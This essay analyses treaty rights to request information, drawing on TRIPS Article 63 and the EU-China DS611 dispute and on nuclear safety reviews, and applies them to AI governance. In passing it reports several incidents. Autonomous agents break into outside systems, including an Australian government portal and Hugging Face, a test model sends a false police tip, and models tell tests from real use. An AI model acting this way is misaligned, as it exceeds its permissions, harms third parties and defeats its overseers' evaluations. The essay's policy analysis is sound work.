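# Information requests under international AI agreements before a formal dispute

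## What an information-request right is and what it would ask of AI developers

An information-request right is a treaty right to ask another state a question and receive an answer without first starting a formal dispute. A formal dispute means a proceeding before a panel, tribunal or court, including the consultations that many treaties require first. The state that asks is the requesting state, and the state that must answer is the requested state. States have written such rights into agreements on nuclear safety, chemical weapons, taxation and trade.

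A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the most capable AI models, and the effects of those models cross borders. OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Australia can examine its own portal, but OpenAI holds the records of what the agents were doing, why nobody stopped them and what has changed since. An information-request right like those in older agreements would let Australia put those questions to the US government, which would be obliged to answer.

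### Neighbouring arrangements

With notification, a state that has had an accident or plans something risky tells others without being asked. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) offers the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident as a model for cross-border AI reporting. US officials also proposed the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 as a means of notification. However, the notifying state chooses when to notify and what to include. A scenario in a guide to *Article 18* of the UN Watercourses Convention, which covers shared rivers, illustrates the problem. State A outlines a project during a presentation at a regional meeting, with work to begin within three months. In its first official message, State B accuses A of failing to give earlier, written notice with an environmental assessment attached.

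Periodic reports follow a fixed schedule and format, so they are useful for comparing one year with the next but poorly suited to settling a recent doubt. Inspections let outsiders check for themselves. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who would visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras. Inspections provide stronger evidence than a written answer, but they require letting foreigners into the facilities. An information-request right yields only a statement, and the requesting state has to decide how far to believe it.

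Information requests are most easily confused with the consultations that open a formal dispute, since in both cases one government writes to another and expects a reply. In practice, they can be told apart by whether the asking state must first allege a breach. In *IPIC/DC/3*, a draft for a treaty on integrated-circuit designs, a state may call for consultations if it considers another state's law or practice "inconsistent with" the treaty, and a disputes procedure follows if the talks fail. Under the London Protocol on dumping waste at sea, reproduced in *International Agreements Conferring Jurisdiction on the Tribunal* by the law-of-the-sea tribunal (ITLOS), either side can demand arbitration twelve months after one state notifies the other that a dispute exists. An information request does not start a waiting period for arbitration, and the requesting state may have to state a doubt but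 does not have to accuse anyone of a breach.

### Six questions for reading a clause

Law Insider, an online collection of legal texts, reproduces a short treaty clause headed "Request for Clarification" that is a useful example. Six questions are enough to analyze it, and they also work on longer clauses.

1. Who may ask? Under the specimen, any state party. Companies, citizens and international bodies get no such right.
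2. What triggers the duty? The trigger is what the requesting state must show or allege before the duty to answer arises. Here it is low: a situation that is ambiguous, or that may raise doubts about the other state's compliance.
3. What may the state ask about? The requested state owes "the necessary information", which is wide but vague. For AI the vagueness matters, because a government could argue that only its own conduct is in question and not that of a private company.
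4. How soon is the answer due? "Without delay", with no number of days. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a limit of ten days, and the drafters of If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, part of a proposed AI treaty, cut that to five because digital developments spread so quickly.
5. What may the requested state withhold? A ground for refusal is a reason the agreement accepts for withholding information, such as trade secrecy or national security. The specimen contains none. I​t hardly follows that governments would hand over secrets; a state with no lawful way to refuse will probably send a thin answer instead.
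6. What follows silence? Both states must keep an Executive Committee informed, so a missing reply would not go unnoticed. The clause provides no penalty.

### From one capital to the other, by way of the developer

Suppose Australia and the United States have both joined an agreement with such a clause. An Australian ministry sends a written question to the contact point in Washington. Officials there work out which agency has the answer or could get it. That agency asks the developer (the company or body that trained the model), in this case OpenAI. Engineers collect the logs and test records, and lawyers review the draft reply. The agency checks what it can and removes anything that a ground for refusal covers, and the contact point sends the rest to the ministry.

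The weak point is the step from the agency to the developer. A treaty binds only the states that joined it, so OpenAI would have no obligation to Australia under the agreement. Nor could OpenAI be the defendant in a formal dispute. FAS's *ARTICLE VI*, a commentary on the nuclear test-ban treaty, notes that only states may bring disputes before the International Court of Justice. The requested state can therefore promise an answer and still fail to get one, unless its own law lets it compel the company to answer.

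The US federal government mostly lacks that power. The Trump administration cancelled earlier requirements for developers to share safety test results with it, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. In September 2026 the heads of the leading companies signed an accord with the president, which was still voluntary when AP published *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) on 4 December. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* notes that the accord neither requires companies to report to regulators nor sets deadlines, and that no federal law specifically requires them to report safety incidents. Some US states have passed reporting laws, but a treaty request would go to the federal government. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, declared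 that developers have a duty to report incidents, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* mentions no means of checking compliance and no sanction.

Bills before Congress would partly change this. The FRONTIER Act would bring in incident reporting, independent audits and model cards (summaries of what a model can do and how its developer tested it), according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report covered incidents to the Homeland Security Department, with penalties of up to $2 million a day. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others.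 Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test, with an unreleased model. If a foreign government asked about that breach, which prompted the bill, Washington might still have no power to obtain the information.

China's government has broad authority over technology companies, but Lee and Hedlin describe oversight split among the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the planning commission and others, while many of the most experienced technical people work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models or inspect its logs. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* likewise finds no clearly empowered body to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. So a treaty clause on AI would need a companion clause committing each party to give a named authority the power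 to collect answers. The European Commission, which sent its first requests to AI developers in 2026, has such a power under EU law and can use it without another government's help.

### What there is to ask about

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, many billions of them in a large model, and they determine how it responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer, alter it, and remove its safeguards through further training. A leak of weights is close to irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. The architecture is the plan for how the weights fit together. Weights, architecture, training data and training methods make up the model details, which a rival could use to copy or attack a model.

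Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers use them to look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, deceiving people or helping to make weapons. The results are usually less sensitive than the test questions, because a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to pass. A safety framework is a document describing how a company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

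What a state might want to know falls into two kinds. Safety-measure information concerns what a developer does to limit risk: evaluations, safeguards, incident reports, the security of its weights. Australia might ask:

- Which control failed when the agents got into the portal, and what has OpenAI changed since?
- Did anyone outside the company test the version now on sale for its ability to break into computer systems, and did the result cross a threshold in the company's safety framework?
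- Has any unauthorised person obtained a copy of the weights in the past year?

Enforcement information concerns what a government has done to apply its rules, through inspections, findings, orders, fines and court rulings:

- Has any US authority opened an inquiry into the intrusion, and what did it find?
- How many incident reports have federal agencies received since October 2026, and how often did they order a change or impose a fine?
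- Has a US court or regulator ruled on a complaint from abroad against an AI developer?

The enforcement questions are easier to answer. The requested state already holds the material, which is often publicly available, and can reply without consulting the company. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which sets out indicators for comparing how countries govern AI, draws on complaint-handling systems and on judgments and administrative decisions about foreign providers. The answers rarely include model details, though a government may want to keep an open investigation confidential. A reply that there has been no enforcement is also useful, because the requesting state learns that a rule exists only on paper.

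The answers to questions about safety measures depend much more on wording. US guidance from October 2026 defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that this definition excludes cases caused primarily by an outsider manipulating the agent. A state that asked about "incidents" and meant to include those cases would get an honest answer that omitted them.

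### Asking early: for and against

A major reason to request information early is that arbitration can be slow compared with AI development. Under a procedure like the London Protocol's, arbitration can begin a year after a state declares a dispute. David Robinson, who recently left a leading post on OpenAI's safety team, told KSL that the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks". The model at issue could be long out of use by the time arbitrators met.

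An early request for information can also correct a mistaken suspicion before it grows. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how, if an AI agent got into sensitive infrastructure, Washington or Beijing could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes exchanges of information so that neither government mistakes a rapid advance in AI for a sign of imminent aggression. Public sources often cannot settle such doubts. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* reviewed thirty companies and found that 60% of the American firms and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks from their products.

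Developers may also be more candid before a formal dispute opens. A frank incident report describes what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which, as Hoefer observes, is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. Once a dispute is open, each side reads every sentence as a possible admission, so lawyers word reports cautiously. A developer facing lawsuits at home may be just as guarded even before a dispute.

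One objection is that states could use information requests to fish for secrets. A detailed answer about how a company protects its model weights would help anyone trying to steal them, and the requesting state may be the most likely thief. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* suggests that governments should agree on a narrow set of claims to check and withhold the weights, training and customer data, evaluation sets and unrelated infrastructure details. If a statement alone would not be convincing, managed access could help by letting an outsider check a fact under conditions that keep unrelated secrets hidden.

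States can also use requests to harass one another or to gain leverage in negotiations. Answering requests takes staff, and Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the US government's testing body for advanced AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, writes that earlier US-China talks on AI turned into "energetic airings of grievances". *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports an American worry that China would demand concessions just for taking part. Requiring states to allege more before they may ask would filter out idle questions, but it would also make requests more like the accusations that the right is meant to avoid.

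A state may also stop answering requests when the answers matter most. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, draws on China's handling of COVID-19 to suggest that Beijing would respond to a major AI security incident by shutting out other countries.

False reassurance is harder to prevent through treaty drafting, because a developer can give it in good faith. In July 2026 a model that Anthropic, another American developer, was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and by Hoefer's account the company noticed only in late September. Had a foreign government asked in August whether that model had contacted any outside authority, the company could have honestly answered "not that we know of", even though the model had. Evaluation results can also give false reassurance.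 Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that small changes in a test's wording can shift the scores and that no set of tests can anticipate every harm, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. "Is the model safe?" is therefore a poor question to send through a treaty channel. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, examine how to turn governance goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For a requesting state, that means asking which version the developer tested, when, who ran the test, and what they found.

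## How the WTO's intellectual property agreement lets states ask about enforcement

TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on patents, copyright, trademarks and other intellectual property, has given governments a right to question one another about enforcement since 1995. It binds every WTO member, including the United States, China and the European Union. The right is in Article 63, which deals with transparency. The best-known requests under it went to China, in 2005 and 2021. Both times China replied that it had no duty to answer. A WTO panel first found such a refusal unlawful in 2025.

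### What the four paragraphs require

*EU Files Request at WTO for Chinese Disclosure of SEP Cases*, a post on the Chinese intellectual property law blog China IPR, reproduces the main paragraphs of Article 63. Article 63.1 requires each member to publish its laws and regulations on intellectual property, together with "final judicial decisions and administrative rulings of general application". The subject matter expressly includes enforcement. The words "general application" cover a rule that applies to everybody, but ordinarily not a judgment that settles a dispute between two companies. Article 63.2, as reproduced by the Japan Patent Office, also requires members to notify their laws and regulations to the Council for TRIPS, the committee of members that reviews how the agreement is working.

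Paragraph 3 gives members the right to request information, in two sentences that work differently. Under the first, each member "shall be prepared to supply" information "of the sort referred to in paragraph 1" in response to a written request. The requesting state does not have to give a reason or allege harm.

Under the second sentence, a member with "reason to believe" that a specific judicial decision or administrative ruling affects its rights under the agreement may also ask for access to it, or ask to be "informed in sufficient detail". This condition is mild, and the ruling can concern a single company. The sentence contains no "shall" requiring the requested state to comply.

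In the WTO's text of the agreement, paragraph 4 exempts members from disclosing confidential information under the first three paragraphs if disclosure would impede law enforcement, be otherwise contrary to the public interest, or prejudice "the legitimate commercial interests of particular enterprises". Article 73 also lets a member withhold any information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The words "it considers" leave much of that judgment to the member asked for the information.

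Article 63 sets no deadline for a reply and does not assign anyone to review a refusal. If a state refuses, the requesting state can ask again, complain in committee or start a formal dispute.

### The first refusal

In October 2005 the United States, Japan and Switzerland used Article 63.3 to ask China for data on its enforcement of intellectual property rights. China replied in January 2006, arguing that the agreement mentions a member's right to request information but no "corresponding obligation of the requested Member to actually follow the request" (quoted in China IPR, *China Responds to EU Article 63 Request*).

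The United States opened a formal dispute over Chinese enforcement in April 2007, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Parties Accept WTO Dispute Settlement Report On China IP Protection* (2009). It did not ask the panel to rule on the unanswered request, so the panel did not test China's reading of Article 63.3. The American Society of International Law's *WTO Panel Report on Consistency of Chinese Intellectual Property Standards* reports that the United States won at least part of two of its three claims. It lost the most important one, about how much counterfeiting a person had to do before China would prosecute, because it did not present enough evidence.

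Eighteen months before filing its complaint, the United States had asked China for enforcement data and had not received it. A full answer might have saved the claim, or it might have shown that the thresholds did no harm. The United States had to argue about Chinese enforcement without the facts that a working right to request information might have provided.

### The European request of 2021

The next request arose from a conflict over mobile phone patents. Phones from different makers work together because they follow shared technical standards, and following a standard requires using certain patents. The owners of those patents promise to license them on fair terms, but they and the phone makers disagree about what is fair. Because a patent is valid only in the country that granted it, the two sides often sue each other in several countries at once.

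An anti-suit injunction is a court order that stops a party from starting or continuing a lawsuit abroad. Kanth (2025) reports for the Third World Network that Chinese courts issued such injunctions in five of these patent cases, beginning with a Supreme People's Court decision in August 2020, and refused one in a sixth. Patent owners who disobeyed faced fines that grew each day. The EU suspected that the orders reflected a policy, but it could not read most of them.

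On 6 July 2021 the EU sent China a written request under Article 63.3 about four of the cases. According to China IPR, the EU had searched China's online database of judgments and found only one of the four. It asked China where the other three were and to provide them, along with any other relevant decisions. Its information about the cases came from press articles and papers in a Texas lawsuit. The EU called the matter urgent because some of the courts had issued their orders without hearing the other side.

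China replied in one page on 7 September, 63 days after the request. According to China IPR, it stated that "There is no such obligation under the TRIPS Agreement for China to respond." It added that the cases were in any event only "for reference" and had no general legal effect. China did say in official communications that the decisions ought to be on the public database, but the EU looked and did not find them there.

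On 18 February 2022 the EU opened formal WTO dispute DS611 by requesting consultations. Its main claims concerned the rights of patent owners. *Enforcement of Intellectual Property Rights*, a page from the US trade representative's office, also lists two transparency claims, one for failing to publish the decisions and one for failing to supply information about them.

### Does a right to ask imply a duty to answer?

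China's textual argument is stronger than it appears in its one-page letter. Article 63 imposes flat duties elsewhere, where laws "shall be published" and members "shall notify" them. Paragraph 3 is softer. Its first sentence requires members only to be prepared to supply information, and its second provides only that a member "may also request" it. A government that signed this text can fairly say that it promised less in paragraph 3 than in paragraph 1. States also tend to be wary of open-ended burdens, and a duty to answer any written question from any of some 160 members would be one.

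In its reply, included in the annex of pleadings to the panel report (WTO, *China*, 2025), the EU argued that China's reading would reduce the first sentence to a mere "mailbox", where members could submit questions but nobody would have to act on them. That would make the sentence redundant, and a long-standing rule of treaty interpretation requires that a provision be read so that it has some effect. China IPR says more bluntly that it is hard to conceive why states would write a right to inquire that nobody has to respect.

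This seems right for the first sentence, because a state that must be prepared to supply information on request does not comply if it refuses every request.

This argument is less convincing for the second sentence. Even without a duty to answer, a right to ask has some use, because the requested state can no longer dismiss the question as meddling and any failure to answer is recorded. The EU also argued that the imperative in the first sentence carries over into the second, and that negotiators meant the second sentence as a separate obligation because they had first proposed it as its own article. That history supports reading the second sentence as separate, but not necessarily as an obligation, since a right to ask can also be separate.

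A second disagreement, about scope, matters more for enforcement information. The EU read information "of the sort" in paragraph 1 to include how a member applies and administers its laws, as well as the texts. It pointed out that members must already publish their laws and notify them to the Council, so a right to request only those texts would add nothing. If the EU is correct, the first sentence might cover the kind of data that the three governments wanted in 2005. Otherwise, a member could provide its criminal code without disclosing how many people it had prosecuted.

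By the time the case reached the panel, China was no longer pressing the claim that no duty exists, at least in its summaries in the WTO annex. It argued instead that the court decisions were preliminary rulings without general application, and so were not information "of the sort" in paragraph 1. China described this condition as "a prerequisite for China having an obligation to respond", which suggests that an obligation arises once the condition is met. The EU was still attacking the mailbox theory in its second summary, so China may have kept making that claim in its full submissions.

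### What the panel held, and what survived

The panel gave its report to the two parties on 21 February 2025. The findings, which the WTO publishes in *Conclusions and Recommendation*, are narrower than most accounts of them.

| Claim | Panel's finding | Appeal | Position after the July 2025 award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63.1, publication of *Xiaomi v. InterDigital* | Breach | China appealed | Arbitrators upheld the finding |
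| 63.1, publication of *ZTE v. Conversant* and *OPPO v. Sharp* | No duty to publish, because neither decision was of general application | None | Finding stands |
| 63.3, first sentence, on "Question V" of the EU's request | Breach | None | Finding stands |
| 63.3, second sentence, on access to specific decisions | No ruling, because the claim fell outside the panel's terms of reference | None | Still undecided |

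The panel found that the information in Question V was of the sort referred to in paragraph 1, so China's "failure to be prepared to supply that information" breached the first sentence of Article 63.3. A government that flatly refuses a proper request therefore breaches the duty, even though the duty is only to be "prepared to supply" the information.

In Question V, the EU asked China only about the legal status of one document, and China broke the treaty by declining to explain it. The document was a set of rules, approved by the Supreme People's Court in 2018, on act preservation, the procedure under which the Chinese courts had issued their injunctions. A footnote in the arbitrators' award, one of two WTO documents called *China* (2025), gives the question's heading as "Guidance on act preservation measures – status". In the panel's view, the EU was in effect seeking a basic description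 of what type of measure the rules were.

EU Reporter's *EU appeals panel report in WTO dispute with China on anti-suit injunctions* (2025) described the result more broadly, as a finding that China must transmit information on intellectual property, including court judgments, to the EU and other WTO members. The conclusions cover only China's failure to publish one court decision and to answer one question. A description of a set of rules is slightly more than the text of the rules, which gives some support to the EU's view of what members can ask for, but it is far less than statistics on raids, prosecutions and fines.

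The second sentence of Article 63.3 would matter most to a state asking about an order against a single company, but the panel never reached the merits of the EU's claim under it. A complaining state defines its case in a document called the panel request. The EU's panel request, as China pointed out, referred to a failure to supply information on "final judicial decisions of general application". The EU later argued that the second sentence covers a much wider class of decisions, and China objected that this was a new claim. The EU responded that the objection came too late and that citing Article 63.3 was enough to include both its sentences. The panel agreed with China that the claim was outside its remit, so whether a state must hand over a specific ruling on request is still an open question.

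The appeal went to three arbitrators under a substitute scheme because the WTO's Appellate Body no longer functions. The EU appealed on its patent claims, most of which it had lost. China challenged the finding that an anti-suit policy existed and the finding on *Xiaomi v. InterDigital*. Neither side appealed the findings on Article 63.3.

On 21 July 2025 the arbitrators reversed the panel on two of the main patent claims and found that China's policy violated the rights of patent owners. The panel's finding on *Xiaomi* stood. Kanth notes that, under the procedure the two sides had agreed, findings that nobody appealed became part of the award. The ruling on Question V therefore now binds China towards the EU. China's appeal over *Xiaomi* could hardly have overturned that ruling, since Question V concerned written rules, not a judgment.

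It is less certain how far the ruling helps other states. Trimble (2025) points out in *The WTO TRIPS Agreement and Conflict-of-Laws Rules in Intellectual Property Cases* that the award binds only the two parties and sets no precedent for the whole membership. If Japan sent its 2005 questions again, China could repeat its 2006 reply. China's position would be weaker, because later panels do read earlier reports, but Japan might have to litigate to prove it.

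### Three years and seven months

The panel issued its report 1,326 days after the EU's request. The EU waited 63 days for the reply and another 164 before it opened the dispute. Consultations, setting up the panel and the proceedings took the remaining 1,099 days, or about three years. The arbitrators' award came 1,476 days after the request, or four years and two weeks.

By then, the EU had little left to find out. All five patent cases had settled, and the injunctions had lapsed before the panel existed. The EU had also worked out the answer to Question V itself, explaining in its pleadings that the Supreme People's Court issues such interpretations of law and that lower courts should follow them. The panel recommended that China bring its measures into conformity with TRIPS but attached no penalty for the years of silence, so a state with something to hide could still benefit from refusing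 to answer, even if it lost the dispute.

The formal dispute gave the EU a stronger right to answers than Article 63.3 had. Article 63.3 requires a state only to be prepared to respond. Under the panel's working procedures, in the WTO annex, each side can send the other written questions after a hearing, and the other side "shall respond in writing" by a date that the panel sets. Such an exchange might have made the dispute unnecessary, but the EU had to start the dispute to get it.

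The right still had some value. A refusal is easy to prove, since the only evidence needed is the request and the reply, whereas the EU needed years of argument to establish that China had an anti-suit policy at all. The panel rejected the EU's main patent claims in February 2025, and the transparency findings were among the few things the EU won. The United States, Japan and Switzerland, the three that had made requests in 2005, also followed the dispute, DS611, as third parties.

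But the right failed as a way to get information in time to use it. Lawyers can sometimes accept a delay of three and a half years in a patent dispute, because patents last about twenty years. A dispute as slow as DS611 would not stop a government from keeping an embarrassing AI incident quiet until the next model came out.

A state that refuses a request might not even have to fear losing a dispute over it. The EU and China got a final ruling only because both had accepted the substitute appeal scheme, which the United States had not joined when the arbitrators ruled. A state outside the scheme can appeal a panel report to the Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the appeal, and the report then has no binding force. For an AI agreement, easier steps between a refusal and a dispute would help: a fixed deadline, written reasons for anything withheld, and a committee that sees both the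 request and the reply.

### An unpublished order against an AI developer

TRIPS would not cover most questions about AI safety, because the information has to concern intellectual property. Suppose that an AI treaty copied Article 63 but replaced intellectual property with AI safety, and that the United States had given a federal regulator the power to issue orders to developers. The regulator orders one developer to stop its agents from logging in to outside systems until it repairs a failed control, but publishes nothing. Australian officials, who suspect that the same failure let an agent into one of their systems, learn of the order from a newspaper. Australia asks the United States in writing for the rules under which the regulator issues such orders, the order itself, and any other orders against the same developer in the past year.

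The rules are easy to request. They apply to every developer, so they fall under paragraph 1, and the first sentence of paragraph 3 covers them. If the United States sent the text of the rules but would not explain their legal status, Australia could cite Question V.

The order would be harder to ask about under the first sentence, because Australia would have to show that an order to one company is "of general application". The panel found that *Xiaomi v. InterDigital* met this test but two similar injunctions did not, so a ruling in a single case can qualify but often will not. The EU argued that Chinese courts had promoted the decisions as examples for later cases. Australia could argue something similar if the regulator had told other developers to treat the order as a model. The order's temporary status would not necessarily disqualify it, since the panel counted the *Xiaomi* injunction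 as a final decision even though it was a provisional measure.

The second sentence fits better because it covers a specific administrative ruling. Australia needs reason to believe that the order affects its rights under the treaty. The newspaper report and its own system logs might be enough, but that depends on which rights the treaty grants. If the treaty obliges each government only to supervise its own developers, the United States could reply that an order to an American company affects no right of Australia's. Even if the order does affect Australia's rights, the United States might not have to answer, because no panel has held that the second sentence obliges the requested state to do so. The United States could send a version of China's 2006 letter, and nothing in DS611 would contradict it.

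The request for "any other orders" probably fails. The second sentence requires a specific ruling, and a state can hardly specify an order it has never heard of. The EU used press reports and a Texas court file to identify orders. Secret orders are harder to find this way, so a treaty meant to cover them would have to let states ask for a list.

If Washington decides to answer in good faith, paragraph 4 lets it withhold only information that is confidential and whose disclosure would do one of the listed kinds of harm. A description of the unrepaired weakness would meet both tests, because readers could exploit it. So would model details and the names of witnesses in an open investigation. (Some trade agreements also protect source code in separate clauses.) It is much harder to see how the date of the order, its legal basis, what the regulator told the developer to do or whether the developer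 has done it could meet both tests.

Paragraph 4 protects only "legitimate" commercial interests. The developer will object that customers may leave if the safety order becomes known, but an interest in hiding the order from a government that the failure may have harmed does not look legitimate. "The public interest" is undefined, however, and an official reluctant to disclose information could use it to withhold a good deal. Neither side's summary in DS611 relied on paragraph 4, so the case offers no guidance on how much the term covers.

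Paragraph 4 protects confidential information, but not every document that contains it. The natural reading is that the United States should black out the sensitive passages and send the rest, or write a summary, which the words "informed in sufficient detail" in the second sentence of paragraph 3 allow. Australia could not check what had been blacked out. If the treaty also copied Article 73, the United States could declare that anything about an agent capable of breaking into computers touches its essential security, and Australia would struggle to prove otherwise. Australia would do best to leave the technical annex out of its request and ask for the date of the order, its terms and whether the developer has complied.

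## How states question each other about nuclear plant safety

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments question one another about civil nuclear power plants on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. They drew up the treaty after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and it took effect in October 1996. Its 98 parties are 97 states and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. The treaty has no sanctions and no court, and its text imposes no clearer duty to answer than TRIPS does. Yet for the latest review, in April 2026, the parties answered almost 99% of the questions they received.

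### From report to review meeting

Article 5 obliges each party to report, before every review meeting, on what it has done to meet each of its obligations. Article 20 gives the other parties "a reasonable opportunity" to discuss those reports and "to seek clarification" of them, in the text reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994). Nothing in Article 20 says that anyone must reply. The expectation of an answer comes from rules that the parties adopted later by consensus, and even those are soft. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023), which the parties have since revised, a party "should" answer every question at least a month before the meeting. (The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, acts as the treaty's secretariat.)

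A review cycle normally takes three years. The latest one went as follows:

1. The parties had until 1 September 2025 to submit their national reports, which cover their laws, their regulator, the safety of their plants and what they have done about points from earlier reviews.
2. They then read one another's reports and had until 15 December to post written questions on a restricted database, where every party can see them.
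3. Written answers were due on the same database by 16 March 2026, 91 days after the deadline for questions.
4. From 13 to 24 April the parties met in Vienna. They split into seven groups, each mixing large nuclear programmes, small ones and countries with no plants. Each state presented its report and took further questions, and its group then agreed on a written review that listed good practices, "challenges" and suggestions.

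The guidelines also give states an incentive to ask questions. A state may join another group's discussion of a report if it has sent a substantive question about that report; otherwise it may only observe.

A state can request information without alleging anything, whereas requests under arms treaties usually start from a suspicion. But the state has to wait for the next review cycle. The next meeting opens on 9 April 2029, so a state that thought of a question in May 2026 could expect a written answer in about March 2029. A majority of the parties can call an extraordinary meeting sooner. Also outside the regular schedule, if a proposed plant is likely to affect neighbouring states, Article 17 entitles them to request the information they need to assess its impact on their own territory.

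### What stays confidential

Article 27 lets each party keep applying its own secrecy laws, including those on personal data, commercial secrets, national security and the physical protection of plants. This is a broader ground for refusal than the one in TRIPS, because the requested state does not have to show that disclosure would cause harm. Unlike Article 63 of TRIPS, Article 27 also requires states to keep information confidential if the state providing it has marked it as protected, and to use it only for the purpose for which they received it. The debates at review meetings are confidential too.

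The IAEA publishes each national report within 90 days after the meeting unless the state objects. The questions and answers stay on the restricted database unless the state that answered them chooses to publish them, and few do. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Nuclear Safety* (2010) that five countries had posted their answers for the 2008 review on the IAEA's public website. Some others publish theirs on their regulators' websites.

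The parties also publish a summary of each meeting. It names the states that did not submit a report or answer questions, but under the guidelines it does not say which state a safety concern is about. Since the parties adopt the summary by consensus, a few states can keep a subject out of it. After the 2023 meeting, a group of governments complained that the summary did not accurately reflect the discussions (*Joint Like-Minded Statement at the Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting*, published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, 2023).

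### The licence as a route to the operator

Power companies run many of the plants. The Convention relies on national licensing to control these companies and gives foreign governments no direct claim on them. Article 7 requires each party to ban unlicensed operation, inspect plants, and enforce licence terms, including by suspending or revoking licences. Article 8 requires each party to have a regulator with enough authority, staff and money, separate from any body that promotes nuclear power. Under Article 19, the licence holder must promptly report significant incidents to that regulator.

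When another state asks about a plant's safety, the nuclear regulator often has the answer on file. If it doesn't, it can ask the plant's operator, which needs the regulator's permission to operate. The US government has no comparable power over OpenAI.

In practice, regulators and operators write the answers together. Canada's regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, prepared the country's answers for the 2014 review with staff from four power companies and Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, a state-owned nuclear company. For the 2026 review, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, according to the report's title page. The French regulator, ASNR, coordinated contributions from other bodies, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Working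 together gets technical detail into the answers, but companies then help to describe their own performance, and readers abroad have to trust the regulator to correct them.

### How many questions get an answer

The figures below come from the Contracting Parties' *Summary Report* (2023) and its successor, the Contracting Parties' *Summary Report* (2026).

| | 2023 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
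| Parties to the Convention | 91 | 98 |
| Did not attend the meeting | 10 | 11 |
| Submitted no national report | 8 | 13 |
| Asked no written questions | 30 | 33 |
| Written questions | 5,112 | 5,481 |
| Answered on time | 4,896 | 5,246 |
| Answered late | 144 | 156 |
| Never answered | 72 | 79 |

Thirteen parties submitted no report in 2026. None of them operates a nuclear power plant, so the gap is less alarming than it looks, although the parties themselves complained that partial participation weakens the review. A lack of resources partly explains the missing reports, since almost half of the governments that answered a GAO survey said it had limited their ability to prepare one. It matters more that Bangladesh, which was building its first plant, was one of three parties that did not answer the questions they received, and that China, which has one of the world's largest nuclear programmes,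 submitted its report late.

These numbers show only that a reply arrived. In 2023 the parties noted that some answers came "without technical substance".

Even so, hardly any governments make the argument China made to the EU under TRIPS, that a right to ask creates no duty to answer, though it would probably have more success under Article 20. One likely reason is that every party both asks and answers questions, so a question is not taken as an accusation and a refusal would stand out. Another is that an answer cannot become evidence in a case under the Convention, because Article 29 provides only for consultation at a meeting when parties disagree. It probably also helps that the people writing to each other are mostly nuclear regulators with similar problems, not trade lawyers preparing for a dispute.

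### A question to Canada after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors lost their cooling. Regulators elsewhere then re-examined their guidelines for severe accidents, the instructions for staff in accidents beyond what the plant's designers planned for. Canada wrote in its next national report that its guidelines were generally adequate, but that its operators still had to finish them and introduce them at every plant, extend them to used-fuel pools and to accidents in several reactors at once, and check them against the lessons of Fukushima. Accidents in several reactors are a particular concern in Canada because reactors at its larger plants share parts of their containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material in.

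Euratom asked when Canada would finish, and whether any significant unexpected difficulties had emerged while operators were checking the guidelines. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission replied in *Responses to Questions Raised from Peer Review of Canada’s Sixth National Report* (2013) that operators had until 31 December 2013, that it was reviewing what they had submitted, and that they seemed to be on track. The last checks, including those on human and organisational factors, would finish by December 2014. One operator, Ontario Power Generation, had extended its guidelines to the fuel pools and run two sets of exercises at each site, but had not finished checking the guidelines or extending them to accidents involving several reactors.

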